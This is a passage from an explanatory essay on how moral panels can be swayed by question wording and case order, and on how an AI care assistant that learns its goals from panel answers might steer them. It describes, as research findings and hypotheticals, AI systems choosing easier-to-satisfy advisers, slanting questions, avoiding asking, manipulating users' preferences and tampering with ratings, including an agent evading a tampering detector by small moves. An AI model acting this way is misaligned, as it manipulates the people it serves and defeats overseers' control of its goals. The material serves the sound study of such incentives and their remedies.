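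The direct vote is also sometimes right by luck. If the danger is serious but disclosure wouldn't help, a member who gets both facts backwards still votes correctly for silence. That may not matter for a single decision, but it matters if the assistant will reuse the panel's reasons. The calculations also assume that members err independently, which is doubtful when they all read the same file from the same questioner. And the calculations don't apply if "serious" is a judgment about how much risk a person should be free to take, because there may then be no fact for the panel to get right.

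Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, suggest that judges hold a "metavote" on which method to use. They would first discuss, for example, whether the outcome or the reasons matter more, whether the issues are independent and how serious the consequences are. Like letting deciders redraw the question, this takes some power away from the questioner. But if Ruth, Tom and Nadia already know one another's views, Tom and Nadia can see that voting on premises would lead to disclosure. If they care mainly about the result, they will choose a direct vote on disclosure by 2 to 1, and the metavote will only repeat that vote. The panel would have to choose its method before seeing the case to avoid this.

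## Wording the question and ordering the cases

Rearranging votes, options or premises can change a panel's decision without changing any member's opinion. The wording of a question and the cases people read beforehand can change the opinions themselves, or at least the answers people give. Psychologists have studied both influences mostly with hypothetical emergencies in which someone must die.

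### The disease problem

The best-known example is from a 1981 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to imagine that the US was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In that group, only 22% chose the first programme.

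Saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die, so both groups faced the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that the wording sets the point from which people count. "Saved" prompts them to count from everybody dying, so 200 survivors look like a gain, and people tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble. "Die" prompts them to count from everybody living, so 400 deaths look like a loss, and people tend to gamble to avoid a sure loss.

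Wording also matters when there is no gamble. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people dilemmas in which one group or another would die. Half the participants read a version worded in terms of killing, and half read one worded in terms of saving. The outcomes were identical, but the wording strongly affected the answers. One dilemma was the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, reports that more people agreed with diverting the trolley when the question described this as saving the five than as killing the one. These descriptions are less equivalent than "200 saved" and "400 die" because they pick out different consequences of the same act, but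 every participant knew that the act had both.

Changing one adjective in a question can change the answer. The study *Wording effects in moral judgments* asked people about 15 cases, using "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". They were more willing to call an act wrong or inappropriate than forbidden or blameworthy. This may only reflect what the words mean, since people can do wrong without deserving blame. The difference would still matter to the care panel, because asking whether telling the doctor is "wrong" may draw more objections than asking whether it is "forbidden", and either answer could become the same instruction to the assistant.

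### How large the average effect is

In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) combined the published experiments that compared positive and negative descriptions, such as lives saved and lives lost. From 3,613 articles they kept 109, which reported 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. To count as a moral judgment, an answer had to concern harm to others, fairness, dishonesty, duties that come with a social position, or purity. They included medical decisions made for someone else, but not those people made for themselves. The two descriptions also had to have the same expected outcome.

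The researchers measured each effect with *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. When different people read the two descriptions, the average *d* was 0.50 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.57), which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect. When the same people read both, it was 0.67, but that figure uses a different measure of spread, so the two are not comparable.

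Published experiments probably exaggerate the effect. McDonald and colleagues found suspiciously few small studies with weak results, and many results clustered just at the usual threshold for statistical significance. They used a standard method to estimate the missing results, which added 93 hypothetical results and lowered the average *d* to 0.22 (interval 0.16 to 0.28). This correction assumes that the missing studies were done but not published, and it could be too large if small studies found strong effects for some other reason. McDonald and colleagues therefore describe the effect as about a quarter to half of a standard deviation.

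The average effect hardly depended on who took part or where. It was 0.52 for students and 0.46 for others, a difference that could be due to chance, and 0.50 both online and in person. It was 0.51 when lives were at stake and 0.43 when they were not, but the second figure is based on only 25 results, and this difference could also be due to chance. The only clear difference was between the original disease problem, at 0.55, and all other cases, at 0.46. Individual results varied far more than chance alone would explain, so the average is a poor predictor of the effect of any particular rewording.

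The evidence also comes from a narrow range of cases. Of roughly 240 results in which different people read the two descriptions, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from modified versions of it, such as one with a different catastrophe. The modified versions averaged 0.53. The remaining 36 or so results would then average only about 0.3, before any correction for missing studies. This is a rough calculation that McDonald and colleagues do not report, but it is a reason for caution about applying the overall average to confidentiality or loyalty.

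Demaree-Cotton would exclude most of this evidence for another reason. People given the disease problem say which programme they favour, and they can favour one without judging that the other is morally wrong. This objection matters to philosophers who want to know whether moral beliefs are trustworthy, but less to the care panel, which also has to choose what somebody should do.

### From an average effect to a majority

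Working out from *d* how many people would change their vote requires some assumptions. The estimates here assume that people's leanings towards or against disclosure follow a bell curve, that people vote yes if their leaning is above a fixed point, and that the wording moves everyone's leaning by the same amount. If the yes vote averages 50% across the two wordings, a *d* of 0.50 means that 40% vote yes under one wording and 60% under the other. A *d* of 0.22 means 46% and 54%.

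An effect of the same size changes fewer votes when most people agree. If average support is about 90%, a *d* of 0.22 moves it only from 88% to 92%, because few people are close to switching. On this conversion, Tversky and Kahneman's famous result of 72% and 22% corresponds to a *d* of about 1.4, nearly three times the uncorrected average.

Suppose the company behind the care assistant draws a panel at random from a large population, and the wording effect is 0.22. The table shows the chance that a majority approves disclosure under the less favourable wording and the more favourable one.

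| Panel size | Population evenly divided | Population about 70% in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 40% or 60% | 82% or 92% |
| 101 | 19% or 81% | Over 99.9% with either |
| 1,001 | 0.3% or 99.7% | Over 99.9% with either |

When opinion is evenly divided, the questioner's wording matters more on a larger panel, because a larger panel averages out accidental differences between members but not the effect of wording that pushes them all in the same direction. By contrast, Feld and colleagues expected larger groups to be harder to sway by reordering proposals. A company that enlarged its panel to guard against manipulation of the vote order could therefore make it more sensitive to wording.

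When 70% of the population favours disclosure, a large panel approves it under either wording. A panel of seven is still somewhat sensitive to the wording, because a random draw from a lopsided population can easily produce a close vote. Whether a vote is close also depends on the voting rule. If disclosure needed a 70% majority, the wording would matter most for the question in the right-hand column.

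These figures assume that members vote independently and that wording affects everyone equally. The result could differ if wording strongly affects a few people and not the rest. But the example shows why a small *d* doesn't mean that wording will have little effect on a particular vote. A questioner who can predict which votes will be close also knows where careful wording is most likely to change the outcome.

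### Whether moral judgments are reliable

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the researchers behind the 2021 analysis, uses framing effects to criticize moral intuitionism. This is the view that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. Demaree-Cotton sets out his argument step by step:

1. A moral intuition needs support from other beliefs if it arises in conditions that make it unreliable and the person ought to know this.
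2. Where framing can sway moral intuitions, they are unreliable.
3. Framing can sway them in a wide range of situations.
4. People ought to be aware of this.
5. In such situations, therefore, moral intuitions need support from other beliefs.

The second step relies on consistency. If someone would approve an act under one description and condemn it under another, and nothing morally relevant differs, at least one of the verdicts must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

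Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step but thinks the second is too quick. She argues that no belief is perfectly reliable, so we should ask how likely it is that the framing determined a person's answer. To estimate this, she uses experiments such as one by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, in which a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. Participants rated the lie when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger. When the friend came first, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton concludes that 22% of people would have answered differently in the other order and 78% would not.

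She did the same for other published experiments, most of which varied the order of cases, and found that on average about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is unjustified if the chance of error is as high as 45%, and the 20% of judgments that would have changed is well below that. She also expects firm convictions about everyday matters to change less than judgments about strange dilemmas.

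McDonald and colleagues object that a gap between two groups is not the chance that a randomly chosen person's judgment would change, because people who move in opposite directions cancel out. In the case of Nick's lie, a 22-point gap could mean that 22% switched in one direction and nobody switched in the other. It could also mean that 34% switched one way and 12% the other, so that 46% changed their answer. Demaree-Cotton assumes that nobody moves against the general trend, so her figure of 80% is the highest stability that the group results allow.

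Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, adds that stable answers can still be consistently wrong. His main argument is that if framing changes how strongly people hold a view, it can change the conclusions they reach when considerations conflict, even if it never turns a yes into a no. He imagines John and Jane, who both think that it is wrong to claim benefits without a legal right to them and that the state should help people with certain disabilities. John feels the first much more strongly and Jane the second, so they may design very different benefit systems. Andow cites an experiment on a variant of the trolley problem in which average agreement with diverting the trolley ranged from 3.10 to 3.82 on a six-point scale, depending on the preceding case.

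If the care panel votes yes or no, a change from strong to mild approval does not affect the count, but it lowers the score if the questioner averages members' ratings. Andow suggests that philosophers could protect themselves by relying on the direction of their intuitions and ignoring the strength, although he doubts that they could fully do so. A panel that did this would lose the information that some members care much more than others.

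The direct way to find out how many people change their answers is to give the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. However, answers can also change when the framing stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart, changing only the characters' names. In one dilemma 10% of participants moved from one side of the scale to the other, and in another 20% did. Researchers who give people both wordings therefore have to allow for this fluctuation before attributing changes to the wording.

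A person and a panel also need different kinds of reliability. A person may be entitled to trust a judgment that has an 80% chance of staying the same when the question is reframed. But if reframing changes the judgments of 20% of a panel's members, all in the same direction, it can turn a 60–40 majority into a 40–60 minority.

### What the deciders read first

The questioner also chooses which case the deciders see first. In a second study, Petrinovich and O'Neill gave some people sets of dilemmas in one order and gave others the same sets in reverse. One set began with the trolley problem and ended with a proposal to kill a healthy person and give his organs to five dying patients. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011) reanalysed the data in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*. On a scale from −5 to +5, average agreement with diverting the trolley was 2.9 when people read that case first and 1.5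 when they read it last. People rejected the organ proposal about as strongly in either order.

Wiegmann and colleagues found the same one-sided pattern in other experiments. Order changed judgments only of acts that people normally approve of, and only when those acts came directly after one that people reject. In an experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, 94% of participants accepted diverting the trolley when they read that case first. Only 78% accepted it after reading the footbridge case, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Just under half accepted pushing the man, whichever case they read first.

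Changing the order of the cases can reverse the majority answer. Wiegmann and colleagues put three intermediate cases between the footbridge and the standard trolley problem, so that each case closely resembled the next. In the standard case, 32% of participants said that the trolley should not be diverted when they saw that case first, compared with 68% when they saw it last. Each group had only about 25 people, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

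A questioner who wanted the care panel to reject disclosure could use this pattern. The panel might first read about an assistant that tells a user's employer about his depression, then about one that tells a user's landlord, and finally about the man who wants no doctor. If the pattern holds outside trolley cases, this order would lower approval of calling the doctor, but putting the doctor case first would not raise approval of telling the employer.

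Researchers disagree about why this happens. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) discuss a proposal that people reason from consistency. On this account, people who refuse to push one man to his death to save five see no relevant difference in the trolley problem, so they refuse again. They point out that other explanations have more direct evidence, including that people update their beliefs after the first case, or that the first case draws attention to a particular chain of causes in the second. They also warn against generalizing from trolley problems to other moral questions.

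People can judge cases differently when they see them side by side rather than one at a time. Rebekah Sager and colleagues asked people about killing one person directly to save many and killing one person indirectly to save a few. People who rated the acts separately judged the direct killing worse, but the judgment reversed when people considered the two together. A plausible reason is that the number of lives saved is hard to judge alone but easy to compare. The care panel might therefore rank two disclosure policies differently depending on whether they appear on the same page.

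The order of facts within a single case also matters. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* varied whether people first learned about someone's intention or the resulting harm, and whether they judged wrongness or punishment first. Later information carried more weight (a recency effect), and one judgment influenced the next (a transfer effect). A case file that ends with the man's plea for secrecy might therefore lead to a different decision from one that ends with his symptoms.

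### Whether expertise or reflection helps

A company that consulted moral philosophers instead of ordinary people might still get answers that depend on the order of the cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested professional philosophers and two comparison groups on trolley problems and other familiar cases, and order affected all three groups to a similar extent. It also affected philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. Among philosophers who saw a side-effect case first, such as the standard trolley problem, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who first saw a case like the footbridge.

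Defenders of expertise could still argue that the philosophers had answered too quickly, or that the affected ones had lacked settled views. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, therefore ran a larger study with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had them in other subjects. Each participant read two trolley-type cases in random order, then two problems modelled on the disease problem, one worded in terms of people saved and the other in terms of deaths. Half the participants were told to think of arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

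On the first disease-type problem, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described deaths, and 32% did when they described people saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. Both gaps are far larger than the average in the 2021 analysis, and the sample was large, so they are unlikely to be small-sample flukes. Rewording the disease problem therefore seems to have a strong effect, even if many other rewordings have a weak one.

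Order also had a substantial effect. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral, participants gave diverting the trolley an average rating of 3.2 (slightly good) when they read that case first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when they read it second. Rehren and Blunden describe the effect in the 2012 study as small, since it was about half a point on the same scale. But even a small shift matters if it moves the average from one side of neutral to the other.

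Reflection did not reduce either effect, although the reflection group took about twice as long over the first trolley case, with a median of 98 seconds instead of 49. Familiarity with the cases, a previously stable opinion and claimed expertise did not reduce them either. Among specialists in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley-type cases as equally good or bad when the standard one came first, and 56% when it came second. The increase was smaller among other philosophers, from 42% to 52%, though that difference between the groups could be due to chance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite a study by Reyna and colleagues in which the disease problem's wording affected intelligence analysts more than college students.

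Unlike in 2012, the order of the cases had no clear effect on philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect, which was 59% in one order and 62% in the other. There is thus stronger evidence that order changes verdicts on particular cases than that it changes general principles. Andow (2018), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, likewise suggests that people's views about which features of a case matter may be steadier than their verdicts. If so, the care panel might give more stable answers about whether a promise of secrecy matters at all than about whether to break this one.

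Participants in the 2015 study also reflected only briefly and alone. A panel whose members spend an afternoon arguing over a case and describe it in competing ways might do better. But the experiment shows that telling people to consider other descriptions is not enough to protect them.

### What an equivalent wording may reveal

Answering two equivalent wordings of a question differently is not always a mistake. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that the choice of wording can leak information, because speakers usually have some reason for it. For example, people are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it was full before, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that someone has been drinking from it. Similarly, an official who says that a programme will save 200 people may be hinting that it is a good one.

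David Mandel offers a related explanation, based on how people read the numbers. They may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. On that reading, the sure programme is better in the first version than in the second, so it makes sense to choose it in the first and gamble in the second.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's data partly test Mandel's explanation. If people read the numbers as minimums, the wording should have had the same effect on the second disease-type problem as on the first. Instead, answers to the second problem moved towards those given under the opposite wording, as though the first problem had anchored them. Philosophers who knew about framing effects should also have realized that the numbers were exact, but the wording affected them just as much. Both findings count against Mandel's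 explanation as a full account of the results, but they do not rule out every form of leakage, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman accept that some other rational explanation may exist.

The order of cases can also convey information. The footbridge case may make a person notice that saving five people can involve using someone, which is a reason to reconsider the trolley case. But order still affected the answers of philosophers who had taught both cases for years and had little to learn from reading them again.

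McDonald and colleagues reply that leakage has to be shown case by case, and that it would change what their estimates of size imply about reliability but not the estimates themselves. It is also hard to excuse the participants entirely, because the experiments assigned the wordings at random, so the wording carried no information about the disease or the programmes. Participants who inferred something from it may have been following a sensible habit, but the habit misled them.

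The wording put to the care panel may well carry information, because a questioner chose it. But if the members take a doctor's reassuring wording as a sign that the danger is small, their vote partly reflects her opinion, and the company may count it as independent support for that opinion. If she chose the words to get a particular result, she is exploiting the members' reasonable habit of treating wording as information.

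Leakage is also a better excuse on questions of fact than on questions of value. A panel has good reason to defer to a doctor about how dangerous an illness is, but much less reason to defer to her, or to the company's designers, about whether a promise of secrecy should outweigh that danger. The company referred that question to the panel because its designers had no special standing to answer it.

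## Why an AI that learns its goals from answers may steer the questions

The questioners in earlier examples, like the Oregon superintendents who wanted larger school budgets, had views on the issue. An AI system can have a reason to prefer one answer even without such a view. If the deciders' answer determines what the system earns points for, the system can expect more points when they choose a goal that is easier to achieve. As Yudkowsky puts it, a system that takes instructions will by default forecast greater success if its users give it easier ones.

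Suppose the company scores the care assistant from 0 to 10 on how well it carries out the panel's decision about the sick man. Keeping the secret requires only silence, so the assistant can expect 10 points if the panel chooses secrecy. If the panel chooses disclosure, the assistant has to call the doctor and then look after a man who feels betrayed, so it can expect only 6. The assistant can refer the question to a panel of patients, which has a 70% chance of choosing secrecy, or to a panel of doctors, which has a 20% chance.

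- Asking the patients is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 points.
- Asking the doctors is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 points.

An assistant that maximises its expected score will ask the patients. It can also gain from how it words the question, since a phrase that makes secrecy ten percentage points more likely is worth 0.4 points. If applying its existing rules has an expected score of 9 points, the assistant does best to treat the case as routine and not ask at all.

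### The child and the two parents

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops the theory of this incentive. "Online" means that the system learns its goal while already pursuing it. The main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The answer "banker" gives the child a reward function that yields 10, while "doctor" gives one that yields only 1, because success as a doctor is harder.

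How much the child can gain by choosing whom to ask depends on what the child already knows about the parents.

| What the child knows | What choosing a parent can do | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but could both say either career | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either career, whatever the other says | Change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
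| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Determine the career | Riggable |

In the last case the child isn't really learning anything. Asking the mother is just a way of choosing to be a banker.

The formal definitions use three ingredients. A policy, π, is the system's rule for choosing actions, including whom to ask. A history, *h*, is everything the system has done and observed by the end. The learning process turns each history into probabilities for the possible reward functions, P(*R* | *h*). The average goal that a policy leads to is then

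*G*(π) = Σ P(*h* | π) · P(*R* | *h*) · *R*,

where the sum covers every history and every reward function. Learning is unriggable if *G*(π) is the same for all policies, both at the start and from any later point. Otherwise it is riggable. In plain terms, the system can't shift its goal on average by choosing whom, when or how to ask. In the second row of the table, asking either parent leads on average to an even blend of the two careers. In the third, asking the mother leads to pure banking and asking the father to pure medicine.

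Uninfluenceable learning meets a stricter condition:

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | *w*) · P(*w* | *h*).

Here *w* is a possible world, a full account of how the environment would respond to anything the system did. Each world fixes in advance how likely each goal is to be the right one. The system's observations only help it work out which world it is in, so it treats an answer as evidence about a fact the system cannot change.

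The second row fails this test. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is the right goal, so banking must be the right goal in that world. But a child who asks the father becomes just as certain that medicine is the right goal, and banking and medicine can't both be the right goal in the same world.

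Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Given a large enough set of possible worlds, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average goal, and therefore the same best policy.

That result does not make unriggable learning safe, as their chess example shows. A coin toss decides whether a system plays white or black, and the system earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. The chance that it will earn the point for a white win is 50% either way, so the learning is unriggable. But the system gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. An auditor who checked only how often care panels chose disclosure overall could miss a similar trick, in which the assistant arranged for each panel to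 give the easier answer in its own case.

Riggable learning can lead an agent to choose an action that leaves it worse off under every goal it might learn. Suppose the child loses one point for asking the mother, whether it becomes a banker or a doctor. The child still asks her, because 9 points as a banker is more than 1 point as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to this kind of sacrifice.

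A developer might try to remove the incentive by rescaling the scores. If the care assistant could expect 8 points from either decision, it would no longer gain by choosing the panel. This works only while the estimates of difficulty are right. If the assistant got better at reconciling patients to disclosure, disclosure would become the higher-scoring answer. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every riggable process leads to a guaranteed sacrifice under some relabelling of its reward functions. Carefully chosen scores may hide the flaw, but the learning process is still riggable.

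### Three kinds of bad questioning in a small simulation

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a grid of twelve squares. Money lies one square north of the start and a stethoscope one square south. The father stands one square west and the mother two squares east. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and every move deducts 0.1. An agent asks a parent by walking to that parent's square, and the first answer settles its goal. Until then, its goal weights the two careers equally.

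The researchers stipulated that the mother's answer was the correct one. They compared the ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" agent, whose goal was whatever the mother would say if the agent went to her.

| What the parents will say | What the ordinary agent does | Value by its own score | True value | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
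| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unpredictable, and they may disagree | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent asks the mother a pointless question, since its training has already shown what she will say. Its goal changes only when it hears her answer, so it spends five moves on a trip that could have taken one. A care assistant built like this might refer cases whose outcome it could predict perfectly, because it needed the panel's approval and not its judgment, and its referral records would make it look conscientious.

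In the second row, the scoring rule alone leads the agent to gatekeep, avoiding a question because asking would lower its score. While its goal is still a blend, the money counts for half its value, so taking it earns 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 points. Asking either parent would leave the agent with a goal under which it could earn at most 1 point. By the mother's standard, the money is worth nothing, so the agent has only lost 0.1 points by moving.

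In the third row, the agent can't predict which parent will give the easier answer, so it asks the nearer one. The parents agree half the time, and the agent then earns 5.2 on average. When they disagree, it follows the wrong instruction and earns −0.3, so its overall average is 2.45. A care assistant might similarly consult whichever panel replied fastest. This does no harm if all the panels would agree. In the simulation, both agents asked the father when the parents always agreed.

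The researchers designed the grid to produce these problems, so it shows that a plausible learning rule can lead to them, but not how common they would be. The agents also learned by repeating the same situation many times, whereas an assistant facing a moral question for the first time would have to predict the panel's answer from other cases.

### Tying the goal to an answer the system cannot change

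The counterfactual agent illustrates a general remedy, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. A system told to pursue the goal written in an envelope an hour ago gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. If it is told to pursue whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. In the third version, the goal is whatever the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the system on. The system can still write in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

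To apply the remedy, a developer chooses a default policy and gives the system the goal it would have learned by following that policy. In the grid, the default policy was to walk straight to the mother. For the care assistant, it could be to send a standard form to a randomly drawn panel. The assistant could then not change its goal by referring the case to patients, because only the panel's answer would count. It would consult patients only if their views helped it predict that answer.

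This removes the system's reason to steer, but someone still has to choose the standard form of the question. If that form asks whether to "betray the man's trust", the goal is whatever the panel would answer. The developer now has more influence, because the form applies to every case. The assistant also has to estimate an answer that it may never observe, whereas the agent in the grid knew what the mother would say or could ask her.

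A novel case may also lack a clear counterfactual. If nobody had switched the assistant on, the man would not have confided in it and no panel would have met. The developer would have to define an imaginary panel and decide how much the panel would know about a conversation that did not happen in that scenario.

Armstrong and colleagues concede that learning which people can modify while the system is running "will almost certainly be riggable". To avoid this, designers must settle much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Yet people refer moral questions to panels because designers could not settle everything in advance. A panel is useful partly because it can add an option, reinterpret the question or reverse an earlier ruling. Each of these freedoms also gives the assistant another way to affect its own goal.

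Designers can settle part of the process before they know the questions, including who will sit on the panel and which form the assistant must use. But the assistant would still classify cases as novel or routine and describe the man's situation, because nobody else was there. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether some compromise could be "almost unriggable" and still easy for people to revise.

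A system has an incentive to steer the questions only if it judges its success by whatever goal it ends up with, can predict the answers at least roughly, and expects to score higher on some goals than on others. If either of the last two conditions fails, it has no reason to favour a particular answer, though it may still ask whoever is nearest.

### When the system can change the deciders' minds

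The child could choose which parent to ask but couldn't change what either parent thought. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies systems that can change what people think. In its model, a person's current state of mind determines how they would score any action, and the system's actions can change that state. In the opening example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, so the assistant does that, and she ends up sincerely content with fast food.

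A developer therefore has to decide which of a person's judgments should count when that person would judge differently at different times. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules, including these five.

| Preferences that the system tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system can gain by making them easier to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections to the change count for nothing |
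| Those the person had at the start | The system may stop the person from changing their mind |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system gets no credit for helping the person improve them |
| All those the person could come to have, none of which may rate the result worse than inaction | Doing nothing may be the only choice left |

In an example of the first rule, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him some loses the system 100 points but turns him into a believer, and showing him more then earns 100 points each time. Over three or more steps, a system that follows his current preferences scores highest by converting him. Under the third rule, if Bob is already a believer when the system first interacts with him, the system scores highest by keeping him one.

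Making the system more short-sighted can prevent manipulation that takes time to work, as with Bob, but it can also encourage clickbait, which attracts users now and loses their trust later. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The researchers could simply declare the mother right in the grid, but even complete knowledge of Alice's past, present and possible preferences would not show which should have authority.

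Some researchers therefore propose to limit influence instead of trying to eliminate it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people partly construct their preferences while interacting with others and with technology, so merely asking a question can change them. They suggest five constraints on an AI system:

- It should not set a person's short-term wants against their longer-term values.
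- The person should still endorse the result afterwards.
- There should be a limit on how far and how fast it changes the person's preferences.
- It should not make factual errors behind those preferences worse.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The third constraint bears most directly on steering. Kanwal and Tran compare the preferences a person is expected to have with the system to those expected under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor, and cap the difference at each step and in total. But their formula compares averages. A system that was equally likely to push a person strongly towards disclosure or strongly away from it might leave the average unchanged. As in the chess example, a condition on averages can miss large effects on individual cases.

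The second constraint has a similar weakness, since a system that has changed someone's values may easily win their endorsement. Catching such changes therefore depends on the cap. Kanwal and Tran also separate the system's actions from the way it frames options, and assign the framing to designers and institutions. An assistant that writes its own questions controls both, and Kanwal and Tran accept that future methods would have to plan the two together. They report no experiments, and they leave open how to measure preferences, which baseline to use and how high to set the cap.

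### Training that takes away the reason to steer

Two older proposals change how a system learns from feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes the first, decoupled approval. Ordinarily, a person rates the action a system has taken. If that action also distorts the rating, for example by flattering the person, the system learns to repeat it. Under decoupled approval, the system picks two actions independently, carries out one and asks for a rating of the other.

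Suppose the assistant flatters the panel while asking it to rate a telephone call to the doctor. The flattery raises the rating of the call, not of the flattery itself, so training does not reinforce flattery. The rating is *d*(*k*) + *c*(*a*), where *d*(*k*) is the panel's true approval of the queried action *k* and *c*(*a*) is the distortion caused by the action taken, *a*. Because the assistant picks *k* and *a* independently, the average distortion over many rounds is the same for every *k* and cannot change their ranking.

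Uesato and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional game in which an agent collects apples. The game stored each rating as the distance between two blocks that the agent could move.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard training plus a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (two versions) | 18% and 26% | 13.4 and 9.5 |
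| Decoupled approval (two versions) | 6% and 12% | 13.7 and 11.9 |
| Ratings the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Judging by the last row, about 6% of episodes seem to involve accidental contact with the blocks. Much of the improvement came from judging each action separately, without rewarding plans to tamper later. Decoupling reduced tampering further. The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time. A pre-trained neural network supplied the approval in this experiment, so the results do not show how well human raters would do.

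Decoupled approval assumes that a distortion affects all ratings equally, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real situations. The method fails when an action raises approval specifically for itself. A slanted question has the same kind of effect, since asking whether to "get the man medical help" makes disclosure look better without improving the rating of silence. Decoupled approval may therefore protect a panel from general flattery, but not from a question worded to favour one option.

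*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) offers a broader method. It calls part of the world "delicate" if the right state for it is hard to specify and it is easy to manipulate for the worse. People's political beliefs are one example, and the care panel's opinions could be another. The designer predicts how those opinions would develop if the assistant took some default action, then scores each possible action as though they had developed that way, so an action gets no extra score for changing the panel's mind.

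Decoupled approval and the counterfactual remedy are special cases of the method. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed but did not stop the change in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations shifted preferences somewhat, so a system with no incentive to change people's opinions may still change them as a side effect.

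The designer also has to predict what would have happened under the default action, and for decisions with several steps, no experiment can fully settle that prediction without further assumptions. Carroll and colleagues class this approach with the fourth rule in their table, which gives a system no credit for improving someone's preferences. If the care assistant explained the illness well and the panel changed its mind for good reasons, the scoring would ignore that change too. Whether this matters depends on how easily designers can distinguish informing the panel from steering it.

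### How far current models have this incentive

Most language models are not in the child's position after release. Developers usually fix the reward function before each round of training. A user's answer then changes what the model does next but earns it no reward, so the model gains nothing directly from an easier answer.

Training can still favour particular ways of asking. Suppose the company retrains the care assistant every night on the cases in which it best carried out a panel's decision. If referrals to patients tend to precede high scores, training will make such referrals more common, even if the assistant doesn't plan this or predict its next score. Retraining therefore creates a slower version of the child's incentive, and more frequent retraining makes the two more alike.

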